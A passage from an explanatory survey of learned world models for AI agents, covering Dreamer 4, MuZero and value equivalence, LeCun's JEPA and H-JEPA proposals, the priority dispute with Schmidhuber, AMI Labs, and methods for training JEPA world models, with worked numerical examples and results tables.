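### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings alone

All these agents practised in the real environment while they were still bad at the task, which would be slow and dangerous for a physical robot. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) therefore sets a harder version of the diamond task. Dreamer 4 had to learn from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game, and use ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

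Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A part with 400 million parameters compresses the video, and another with 1.6 billion predicts the next compressed frame by starting from noise and cleaning it up in four passes. In the first of three training phases, the world model learns from the recordings. In the second, a policy learns to imitate the recorded players on each of 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore", while another output learns to predict whether the task has succeeded. In the third, the policy practises inside the world model, which no longer changes.

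In the last phase, the agent could learn to exploit the model's errors, as in the Doom experiments, because it can't return to the game to discover that a trick doesn't work. Dreamer 4 penalises the policy for moving too far from the imitated behaviour, which keeps it near situations that the recordings cover. The design also prevents the task from influencing the world model's predictions. The policy can read the world model's internal state, but the world model receives only actions from the policy. If it also received the task, it might learn that asking for iron makes iron appear, since players with that task in the recordings often found some.

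Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, an earlier imitation agent | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0.0 |
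| Imitation, starting from the world model | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

VPT had learned from about 270,000 hours of video, a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to VPT, because all the other agents in the table received a fixed list of subtasks as instructions during the test, ending with mining diamonds. Without instructions, the agent that imitated from scratch made a stone pickaxe in only 8.8 per cent of episodes.

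The last two rows show the separate effects of two uses of a world model. Features learned from predicting video raised imitation's success rate on the iron pickaxe from 0.6 to 16.9 per cent, and imagined practice raised it further to 29.0 per cent. Practice made almost no difference to the easy items but mattered more as the tasks got longer. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to 13. The agent found seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, which shows that an agent can learn the whole sequence offline, though it can't yet repeat it reliably.

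Dreamer 4 still predicts the game imperfectly. Its memory covers 9.6 seconds, so it can forget what was behind the player, and objects in its predicted inventory sometimes change. Dreamer 4 puts the policy and the world model in one network. Zhu describes a similar design in recent world-action models, which use shared representations to predict the world and generate actions.

### MuZero: a model with no picture of the world

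Programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero had beaten the best players of Go and chess by searching through possible moves, but their programmers had to supply the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement. MuZero learns a model to search with, and the model consists of three networks:

- The representation network turns past observations into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o_1, …, o_t).
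- The dynamics network takes a latent state and a possible action and returns a reward and the next latent state, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k−1}, a^k).
- The prediction network estimates, from any latent state, which actions are promising and how much reward will follow, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of imagined futures. Each simulation starts at s⁰ and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one it hasn't tried. The score is the average value found so far plus a bonus, which is large for actions to which the prediction network assigns a high probability and shrinks as the search visits them. The dynamics network then computes the new state, the prediction network evaluates it, and the search uses the result to update the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks an action according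 to how often the search visited each one.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes its first observation and runs the dynamics network for five steps with the actions it really took. At each step it compares three predictions with their targets:

loss = reward error + value error + policy error.

MuZero's reward target is the reward the agent received. In board games, the value target is the final result. In Atari, it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of the rewards after those. The policy target is the share of visits the search gave to each action, so the prediction network gradually learns to predict immediately what the search needed hundreds of simulations to compute.

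MuZero's training loss has no term comparing the latent state with the board or the screen, so the state need not contain enough information to reconstruct either. The state predicted for an imagined move also need not match the one MuZero would compute after observing that move. As Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, MuZero can therefore learn whatever internal rules best support its search.

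MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its Go play kept improving as search time rose to ten seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, a record at the time. Longer searches helped much less in Atari, where the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations and MuZero played well even when it followed its prediction network without searching. This may be because the model was less accurate or because the network had already learned from earlier searches.

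DreamerV3, whose model rebuilds the screen, later outscored MuZero on Atari. At 200 million frames per game, its median score was 830 per cent of a human player's, compared with 693 per cent for MuZero. This doesn't settle which prediction target is better, since the two agents differ in many other ways and the DreamerV3 benchmarks include no board games. EfficientZero, which builds on MuZero, scored higher than DreamerV3 when each agent had only two hours of play, though under altered rules. It adds a loss that pulls each predicted latent state towards the one computed from the real next observation. This gives the model more to learn from but constrains its latent states more than MuZero does.

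### Value equivalence

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a theoretical account of why a model like MuZero's can be enough. The definition uses the Bellman update, which estimates the worth of a state by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

Here π is a policy and v is a function that gives the value of each next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy with a function from those sets, even if the models differ in every other way.

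The icy path shows what this allows. An accurate model, in which crossing is worth 10 and a fall −10, values the path at 4. A second, simpler model contains no falls and predicts a reward of 4 for taking the path. For these values, the two models are equivalent under every policy. But if padding makes a fall harmless, the accurate model gives 7 and the second still gives 4, because their equivalence did not cover a fall worth 0.

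A larger set of policies and functions leaves fewer acceptable models. If the set contains every function, it includes one that equals 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, and the update for that function determines the exact probability of reaching that state. Only the true transition function matches the updates for all such functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats this kind of learning as deliberate misspecification, in which the model is right about values but may be wrong about observations.

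*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) applies the idea to long-run value. The model must give the correct total future reward for each policy in the set, with no separate set of functions. A simplified form of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the model's error by this standard. But MuZero trains only on the actions it took, and the theory doesn't guarantee correct values for policies it has never followed, which planning must evaluate to find better ones.

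### How well MuZero's model judges other policies

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts rewards. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for each sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

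For MuZero's own policy, predictions a step or two ahead were nearly perfect, but the errors grew steadily up to the five or ten steps used in training. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data. The errors were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model saved early in training was also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agent learned later, so a search using that model would have been very unlikely to find them.

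He and colleagues then compared planning with the learned model to planning with the true one. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value estimates at the ends of the search tree with random play inside the model. When they also removed the prediction network's preferences among actions, so that the search had to explore freely, planning with the learned model worked to some extent on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. With the preferences restored, it improved on the prediction network's own choices for the pole and the spacecraft, though much less than planning with the true model did, and brought no improvement in Breakout.

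This suggests that the preferences not only save time but also keep the search among actions that MuZero often takes, where its model is fairly accurate, much as Dreamer 4's penalty keeps its policy near the recorded behaviour. He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving its networks a better representation of values and policies. However, the tasks were small and had no randomness, and the complete MuZero, with its value estimates in place, played substantially better with search than without. Its success in Go is also hard to explain if the model is useless for planning. Still, a loss designed for value equivalence did not produce a model that was value equivalent for unfamiliar policies.

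### What a change of task costs

Suppose an agent that has learned to find diamonds in Minecraft must now collect wool. A world model trained to reconstruct the screen already represents sheep, because they appear on it. The agent still needs a new reward predictor. With one, PlaNet could plan for wool immediately, while Dreamer would first have to retrain its actor and critic, which it could do in imagination with the same world model. Hafner and colleagues gave this kind of transfer as one reason for learning a world model.

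MuZero's model may not represent sheep, since they make no difference to finding diamonds. Its dynamics network predicts the old reward, and its value estimates and action preferences were learned for finding diamonds. All three networks would need further training. This could be done without new play by labelling old recordings with rewards for wool. Even so, the existing model might offer little help in learning the new task.

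To stay flexible, a model that reconstructs images uses capacity on details such as clouds and leaves that may never matter to any task. It can also miss something important that covers only a few pixels. So far, its flexibility is supported more by argument than by measurement. DreamerV3 never reused a world model for a second task. Dreamer 4 used one model for 20 tasks, but they were all steps towards getting a diamond, and the recordings contained examples of each. Reconstruction would also help a model judge unfamiliar policies when data are scarce, He and colleagues expect, but they did not test this.

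Neither approach helps much if the new task takes place in a setting that the training data doesn't cover. Hafner and colleagues found that a version of Dreamer 4 trained only on Minecraft's ordinary landscape made poor predictions in the Nether, an underworld of lava and red rock. They then added video of the Nether and another region, the End, without the players' actions. On two measures of image accuracy, the model achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that a full set of action records would have brought. MuZero couldn't have learned from that footage, because its loss requires actions and rewards, which the video lacked.

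## LeCun's case: an agent that plans by predicting in an abstract representation

Dreamer and MuZero learn a task by practising it thousands of times, either in the game or in imagination, whereas a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun (2022) starts from this comparison in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and suggests that the teenager needs so little practice because of a world model acquired years earlier. Someone who already knows how heavy objects move can foresee that a car will skid if it takes a bend too fast, and slow down, while an agent without a world model may need thousands of trials to discover this. Infants learn much of this knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching, such as that hidden objects still exist and that unsupported ones fall.

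LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" in June 2022. It is a position paper that presents a design for a complete agent, without experiments, to address three problems. The first is how machines can learn to represent and predict the world mainly by observation, because trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. The second is how they can reason and plan by methods compatible with gradient-based learning, which calculates how a small change to each number in a network would alter its error. The third is how they can represent situations and plans at several levels of detail, so that they can plan far ahead without predicting every movement.

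### The modules of the agent

| Module | Function |
|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensor data |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions, and fills in what perception missed |
| Intrinsic cost | Computes the agent's immediate "discomfort" by fixed rules |
| Trainable critic | Predicts future intrinsic cost |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs |
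| Actor | Computes an action directly or searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other modules to the task at hand |

The two cost modules take the place of the reward in reinforcement learning. The total cost of a state s is a weighted sum,

C(s) = Σ_i u_i IC_i(s) + Σ_j v_j TC_j(s),

in which each intrinsic term IC_i represents one basic drive. For a robot, these terms might measure a low battery, too much force on a joint or closeness to a fire. The configurator sets the weights u and v, but nothing can retrain the intrinsic terms themselves. LeCun considers this necessary to stop the agent's behaviour from drifting in a bad direction, and would put safety guardrails among these terms.

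The critic, made up of the terms TC_j, learns from memory. It takes a stored state and predicts the intrinsic cost the agent recorded some time later, and training reduces the squared error of this prediction. The critic serves the same purpose as Dreamer's.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the formula behind its reward, so it has to try actions to find out which ones earn reward. In LeCun's design, the cost is a function inside the agent, so the agent can use its world model to calculate how changing an action would change the cost, much as Schmidhuber's 1990 system did with predicted pain. This is LeCun's answer to the second problem, and a reason to regard the design as closer to control engineering than to reinforcement learning.

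The agent has one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. Knowledge gained in one task is then available in others, whereas separate models for each skill would each have to learn about gravity. But with only one model, the agent can plan only one task at a time. LeCun speculates that people also have a single world model, which would explain why they can think through only one difficult task at once.

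### Reacting and planning

The agent can act in two ways, which LeCun calls Mode-1 and Mode-2 after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast "System 1" and slow "System 2". In Mode-1, the perception module encodes the observation x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x). A policy network then computes an action from that state, a[0] = A(s[0]), without making predictions or comparing alternatives.

Mode-2 uses the world model:

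1. Perception encodes the current observation as s[0].
2. The actor produces an initial sequence of actions, a[0] to a[T].
3. The world model predicts the resulting states one after another, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of these states.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat until the plan stops improving.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, then observes the result and plans again.
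7. The memory stores the states and costs, from which the critic later learns.

Suppose the initial plan takes a car at 20 metres per second into a bend that is safe only up to 15. The world model predicts a skid, which has a high cost. The gradient shows that braking slightly harder in the earlier steps would lower the total cost, so the actor adjusts the plan in that direction and the model predicts again. This works well when costs change smoothly with actions. For a decision with no halfway point, such as a choice between two roads, the actor may need a tree search like MuZero's instead.

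Mode-2 is model-predictive control with a learned model and a partly learned cost. PlaNet already planned in much the same way, though it sampled action sequences rather than following gradients. Because planning is slow and occupies the agent's only world model, LeCun proposes training the Mode-1 policy to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 finds. The agent can then perform a practised skill without planning, leaving the world model free for other tasks. MuZero's prediction network learns from its search in a similar way.

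### Energy instead of probability

All this requires a world model that can handle an uncertain future. A language model handles uncertainty by giving each word in its vocabulary a probability, which is practical because the vocabulary is finite and the probabilities only have to sum to one across it. A video frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with three colours and 256 levels of each, can take 256^{12,288} different values, a number with nearly 30,000 digits, so no network can list a probability for each.

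LeCun therefore begins with a weaker requirement. An energy function F(x, y) takes what the agent has observed, x, and a possible continuation, y, and returns a single number. The number is low if the two are compatible and higher if they aren't. Many different continuations can have low energy at once, and their energies don't have to sum to anything. One can turn energies into probabilities with the formula

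P(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(−F(x, y′)),

but the sum below the line runs over every possible continuation. An energy function avoids having to calculate it.

Training such a function is harder than defining it, because training must lower the energy of pairs that occurred together and also keep the energy of other pairs high. Lowering the energy is easy, but doing only that could produce a useless function that gives low energy to every pair.

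### The joint-embedding predictive architecture

Suppose x is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road and y is a video from a few seconds later. A model that makes a single prediction of y from x, and is trained to minimize squared error, will average the two possible futures into a blur. It will also have to predict every leaf on the trees. A generative model with a random input can produce either future without blurring them, but it still has to predict the leaves because it outputs the complete video. LeCun's main objection to generative models is that they can't ignore such details.

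A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, never outputs an image. One encoder turns x into a latent representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x with the help of a latent variable, z, which stands for whatever x doesn't reveal about y. The energy is the prediction error, measured between representations by some distance D:

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

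F(x, y) = min_z E(x, y, z).

The second line means that the model tries the possible values of z and keeps the one that fits best.

In the example, let z be 0 for the left branch and 1 for the right. For simplicity, let the representation be one number, the car's sideways position, with −1 on the left branch and +1 on the right. The predictor outputs −1 for z = 0 and +1 for z = 1. If the car in y is at −0.9, the squared error is 0.01 for z = 0 and 3.61 for z = 1. The energy is the smaller error, 0.01, and the best-fitting z shows that the car turned left. A car at +0.9 has the same low energy. A car at 0, in the field between the branches, has an energy of 1 for either value of z. Without z, a predictor trained on equal numbers of left and right turns would output 0, so a car in the field would have the lowest energy.

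A JEPA can handle what it can't predict in two ways. The encoder can leave a detail out, so that two videos that differ only in their leaves have the same representation and the same energy. Or z can hold the detail, as it does the choice of branch. Both can make prediction trivial if taken too far. If the encoders return the same numbers for every input, the error is always zero, a failure called representation collapse. If z can hold as much information as s_y, the predictor can copy z, and every future has zero energy, however implausible. Training has to keep the representations informative and limit the information in z.

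When the agent plans, it can't infer z from y because y hasn't happened yet. It has to try several values of z, just as it tries several actions. LeCun sees no conceptual difference between the two kinds of variable, although the agent chooses its actions and has to be ready for any likely z. With two possible values of z at each step, a ten-step plan has 1,024 possible outcomes, so the agent must sample some and discard unpromising ones. It can then select the actions with the lowest average cost, and may also penalise plans whose cost varies a lot.

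Choosing an action can still require probabilities. On the icy path, the right choice depended on whether the chance of crossing exceeded 0.6, and an energy function that rates both crossing and falling as plausible can't determine that. LeCun would draw z from a probability distribution, which is feasible because z is small. His proposal therefore needs probabilities over a few hidden causes but not over images. *VJEPA* (2026) goes further and trains a JEPA to represent a probability distribution over future latent states, a capability the paper presents as missing from earlier JEPA world models.

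A JEPA differs from Dreamer and MuZero in what it ignores. It keeps what it can predict, whatever the task. If this works, a model of a Minecraft world would include sheep before any task required wool, and would leave out the movement of the grass. But it might also keep useless details that are predictable, such as the hands of a clock on the wall, and leave out vital ones that are hard to predict, such as whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. LeCun suggests adding outputs trained to predict variables that matter, which would help, but someone would have to identify those variables in advance.

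### One journey, planned at two levels

A driver can predict the exact path of a car for the next few seconds. The path over the next half hour depends on traffic lights and other drivers, but the driver can still predict roughly when the car will arrive. LeCun concludes that long-range predictions should leave out more detail, so he proposes stacking one JEPA on another. In this hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA), the lower network makes short-term predictions from detailed representations. The upper network compresses those representations further and predicts over longer periods.

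Planning runs from the top down. Suppose a commuter is in the kitchen at eight o'clock and has to be at work by nine:

1. The lower encoder represents the scene in detail, including where the car keys are. The upper encoder reduces this to little more than being at home at 8.00.
2. The upper level compares sequences of coarse steps, such as driving to the station and catching a train, or driving all the way. It predicts that the train would get the commuter to work at 8.50 and the car at 9.10, so it selects the train.
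3. The first coarse step is a condition for the lower level to meet: be at the station by 8.20. The lower level's cost measures how far a predicted state is from meeting it.
4. The lower level searches for detailed steps with a low cost, such as walking to the car, starting it and driving off.
5. The commuter takes the first of these steps, and planning begins again from the new situation.

A real agent would need more levels below these, down to the control of individual muscles. Planning at several levels shortens each search. An agent that chose an action every tenth of a second and planned the hour at a single level would have to consider sequences of 36,000 actions. Here the upper level plans two steps, and the lower level plans only as far as the station.

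The procedure can fail if the upper level sets a condition that the lower level can't meet, for instance because a road is closed. LeCun calls the top-down version greedy and suggests optimizing the plans at all levels together, but doesn't work out how.

### What the proposal left open

The most serious gap is in the configurator, which LeCun calls the "most mysterious" part of the design. It is supposed to divide a complex task into achievable subgoals and adjust the cost function for each one in turn, but the paper doesn't explain how it would learn to do this. In the commute example, the upper level could consider the station only because its representation already included stations and its search already included driving to one.

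LeCun also left open how best to limit the information in z, how the memory should work, and how the actor should search when gradients don't help. Nor did he settle how much an agent can learn by watching and how much it must learn by acting, and the hope that it will need few trials depends on the answer. *VJEPA* describes H-JEPA as a blueprint without a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. That is slightly harsh, since LeCun named an existing method, VICReg, for training each level. But nobody had trained the whole stack, and the first doubt LeCun listed was whether anyone could build one and train it from video.

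*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, trained stacks of up to four levels together. Each level uses time steps twice as long as those of the level below. The agent receives an image of its goal, and the top level searches for a sequence of coarse actions whose predicted end state is close to the representation of that image. The first state it predicts on the way becomes the subgoal for the next level down, and the bottom level outputs real actions.

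The clearest success was in a simulated maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. A three-level planner reached the goal in 73 per cent of trials, compared with 18 per cent for a single-level planner, and used less computation. The higher levels kept the robot's position and largely dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. In another environment, the higher levels dropped a moving dot that occasionally jumped to a random place. Nobody had labelled either detail as irrelevant, so these results support LeCun's claim that an encoder can learn what to leave out by learning to predict.

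Zhang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of longer time steps from the effect of more abstract representations. A three-level planner that used the same representation at every level succeeded in the maze a little more than half as often as the full planner. A planner that scored plans in the third level's representation without dividing up the search succeeded only 22 per cent of the time. Neither change alone explains most of the improvement.

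Not every task benefited. Abstraction appeared only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, and the object-handling tasks showed little of it. The three-level planner did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The simulated tasks all had a fixed camera and background. For videos of real robots, the model needed an additional training signal, and the researchers tested its plans against recordings rather than on a robot.

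LeCun was unsure whether one could build an H-JEPA, and these results show that one can, at least for small worlds. But the system still lacks a configurator. A person provides the goal image, the subgoals come at fixed intervals on the way to it, and no part of the system decides that a task requires, say, finding the keys first.

### The dispute over priority

LeCun wrote that "almost all" the ideas in the paper were old and that he was not claiming priority for any of them. Later in the paper, however, he lists four contributions as perhaps original: the architecture made entirely of differentiable modules, H-JEPA, the family of training methods, and the use of H-JEPA for planning under uncertainty. In a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called the paper a working document. He had posted it online so that people could suggest changes and further references, and Schmidhuber had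 already commented.

Schmidhuber's objections concern three pieces of work. In *Deep Learning*, a history he has updated several times, Schmidhuber (2019) points to a 1990 agent whose controller learned through a recurrent world model. He also describes a subgoal generator from that year. One network learned to predict the cost of getting from any start to any goal, and another used the first network's gradients to find intermediate goals that made the total cost small. Schmidhuber claims that this solves, "at least in principle", what LeCun had called an open problem. The qualification matters because the method needs a network that can already estimate the cost of getting between any two situations, and learning such estimates for a complicated world is a large part of the difficulty.

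The third claim is about JEPA itself. *Discovering Predictable Classifications* (Schmidhuber and Prelinger, 1992) gives the example of a listener who hears "Henrietta eats" and can predict that the next word will name a food, but not which food. The system has two networks. T2 receives the next word and classifies it, and T1 receives the earlier words and predicts T2's output instead of the word. One part of the loss is the squared difference between the two outputs. Another part encourages T2 to give different outputs for different inputs, since otherwise it could put every word in a single class and make T1's prediction trivial. In a test with eight two-symbol sentences, T2 found the four predictable classes of second symbol in all ten runs.

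This is the central idea of JEPA, including a defence against representation collapse. However, the 1992 method has no latent variable for alternative outcomes, and its predictor takes no actions as input, so an agent could not have planned with it as it stood. Schmidhuber and Prelinger compare their system with a 1989 method by Sue Becker and Geoffrey Hinton that made the outputs of two networks informative about each other. LeCun credits Becker and Hinton with the first joint-embedding architecture of the type his paper favours. His reference list includes Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* but none of Schmidhuber's work from the early 1990s, so the complaint about missing citations has some basis.

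VentureBeat added an editor's note about Schmidhuber's earlier research to its article on the 2022 paper. LeCun has been less accommodating, joking in a reply that he wrote f(x) = 0 in high school and so invented everything, since every theory is a special case of it. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the reply as *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX*.

### From Meta to AMI Labs

SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) reports that LeCun had led Meta's AI research group for more than a decade. He announced in late 2025 that he was leaving the company. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that within a month he was in talks to raise money for a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs. In March 2026 the Paris-based company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office.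 Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put its value at $3.5 billion before the new money, which implies about $4.5 billion afterwards.

LeCun has also continued to make the case publicly, for example in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika. AMI Labs' stated aim is close to that of the 2022 paper. In a statement quoted by EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the company promised systems that predict "how actions lead to consequences" and use those predictions to plan. Zhang, LeCun and their three co-authors on the 2026 H-JEPA paper all list AMI Labs as an affiliation.

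## How JEPA world models are trained and what they have achieved

Unlike Dreamer, a JEPA doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so its prediction error doesn't prevent representation collapse, in which the encoder returns the same numbers for every input. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) calls preventing this collapse one of the central challenges in training a JEPA.

### Why prediction error is not enough

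Suppose an encoder represents each video frame as one number, and a training batch contains four frames showing a car at different points along a road. The table shows three possible encoders, each with its predictor.

| Encoder | Representations of the four frames | Predictions | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.3, −0.7, 0.7, 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Shrunken | −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 | −0.13, −0.07, 0.07, 0.13 | 0.0004 |
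| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The shrunken encoder contains the same information as the useful one, at a smaller scale, yet its error is a hundred times lower. Every bit of shrinking lowers the error, so gradient descent tends to drift toward the constant encoder unless something else in the training opposes it.

### Ways to prevent collapse

Contrastive training adds mismatched pairs of frames, picked at random. The loss pulls together the representations of consecutive frames and pushes apart those of mismatched ones. An encoder that gives every frame the same representation can't separate the mismatched pairs. LeCun objected in 2022 that this method may need an enormous number of mismatched pairs when the representation is large, because the loss pushes representations apart only where it has an example pair.

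I-JEPA, which learns from images, and V-JEPA, which learns from video, rely on a slowly changing target instead. Both hide patches of the input and predict the representations of the hidden patches. They keep two copies of the encoder. One copy processes the visible patches and learns in the usual way. The other, the target encoder, supplies the correct answers, and its weights are a running average of the first copy's past weights. V-JEPA 2 minimizes

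‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁,

where x is the video with patches missing, y is the video with those patches, Δ marks their positions, P is the predictor, E is the encoder and Ē is the target encoder. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. A constant encoder would still have zero error, but in practice training doesn't usually arrive at one. Maes and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't, in general, minimize any well-defined objective, so it is hard to explain why it works or predict when it will fail.

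VICReg penalises collapse directly by adding a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ) for each number in the representation, where σ is that number's standard deviation across the batch. In the example, σ is 1.29 for the useful encoder, 0.13 for the shrunken one and 0 for the constant one, so the penalties are 0, 0.87 and 1. When these are added to the prediction errors, the useful encoder has the lowest total. Another penalty discourages the numbers from varying together, since an encoder could otherwise avoid the first penalty by repeating one number. PLDM, a world model based on VICReg, also has terms for how representations change over time. Its loss has seven terms, with six weights to tune.

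A model can also avoid collapse by using a pretrained encoder and keeping it frozen. DINO-WM trains only a predictor on top of DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on about 124 million images. The drawback is that the world model can represent only what the encoder captures.

*Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these remedies on three small simulated tasks, with 1,000 random recordings for each. In the first two tasks, the agent had to get past a wall through a door, taking short steps in one and longer steps in the other. In the third, it had to find its way through an unfamiliar maze. Agents trained with variance and covariance penalties succeeded in 55, 89 and 54 per cent of trials respectively, compared with 49, 59 and 50 per cent for contrastive training and 46, 43 and 4 per cent for the slowly changing target.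 V-JEPA 2 used the slowly changing target successfully with far more data, so the maze result mainly shows that this method is sensitive to the conditions.

### LeWorldModel's two-term loss

In 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced a regulariser called SIGReg as part of their LeJEPA method. SIGReg replaces the separate penalties with one requirement, that the representations in a batch follow a standard bell curve in every direction. *QQWorld* (Yu, Hu and Xu, 2026) reports that Balestriero and LeCun showed this distribution is the only one that minimizes the risk of error when the representations are later used for prediction.

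Checking a distribution over hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg checks many one-dimensional shadows of it. It draws 1,024 random directions and projects every representation in the batch onto each, which gives one list of numbers h_1, …, h_N per direction. If the lists for all possible directions follow a standard bell curve, so does the whole distribution. The Epps–Pulley test measures how far each list is from that ideal:

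T(h) = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^{−t²/2}|² dt, with φ(t) = (1/N) Σ_n e^{ith_n}.

Here φ is the list's characteristic function, which describes how its values are distributed, e^{−t²/2} is the same function for the bell curve, and w gives less weight to large t. At t = 1 the bell curve's function equals 0.61. The useful encoder in the example gives 0.47, the shrunken one 0.99 and the constant one 1, so the test penalises the last two much more heavily.

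LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, trains an encoder and a predictor together on recorded images and actions, using only the prediction error and this test:

loss = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ SIGReg(Z), with ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t).

Z is the set of all representations in the batch, and SIGReg(Z) is the average of T over the 1,024 directions. The weight λ is normally 0.1 and is the only setting that needs much tuning. On Push-T, the standard block-pushing task, any λ from 0.01 to 0.2 gave a success rate above 80 per cent. The model has 15 million parameters, about 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor. It compresses each image into 192 numbers and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, without a target encoder, rewards or image reconstruction.

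### Planning in the latent space

Most of these models plan with the cross-entropy method, which PlaNet also used. A JEPA world model doesn't predict rewards, so the planner encodes an image of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a similar representation.

Suppose a cart's representation is simply its position, z. The cart starts at 0, the goal is at 2, and the model predicts that an action a moves the cart to z + a. The planner draws five plans of two actions each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It scores each plan by the squared distance between the predicted end and the goal:

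| Plan | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 1.6, then 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| −0.7, then 0.2 | −0.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.1, then −1.1 | −1.0 | 9.00 |
| −0.4, then 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.96 |

The planner keeps the two best plans and averages them, action by action, to get 1.05 and 0.75. It draws the next five plans from a narrower bell curve around those values. One of these might be 1.3 followed by 0.7, which ends exactly at the goal. After a few rounds the plans hardly differ, and the agent acts on their average. If the wheels slip and the cart reaches only 0.9 instead of 1.3, the next search starts from 0.9.

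LeWorldModel plans with the cross-entropy method, drawing 300 plans per round and keeping the best 30, for up to 30 rounds. Each plan has five steps of five actions. Since the model is differentiable, the planner could instead follow gradients, as LeCun proposed in 2022. On Push-T, however, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 84 per cent for gradient planning with Adam and 26 per cent for plain gradient descent.

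### V-JEPA 2: from internet video to a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) tested LeCun's hope that a machine could learn most of what it needs by watching. An encoder with a billion parameters first learned to fill in missing patches of more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions. With a small network trained on top, it could then predict from video of someone cooking which action would begin a second later. Its top five guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system.

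Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. For each quarter-second of video, the predictor received the current representation, the state of the gripper and the change in that state, and learned to predict the next representation. They also trained it on its own output over two steps to limit the build-up of errors. The recordings included failed attempts and had no labels for task or reward. The resulting world model is called V-JEPA 2-AC, where AC stands for "action-conditioned".

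The team ran it, without further training, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They compared it with Octo, a network that outputs actions directly. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the whole collection that the 62 hours came from. Each figure is the success rate over ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
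|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
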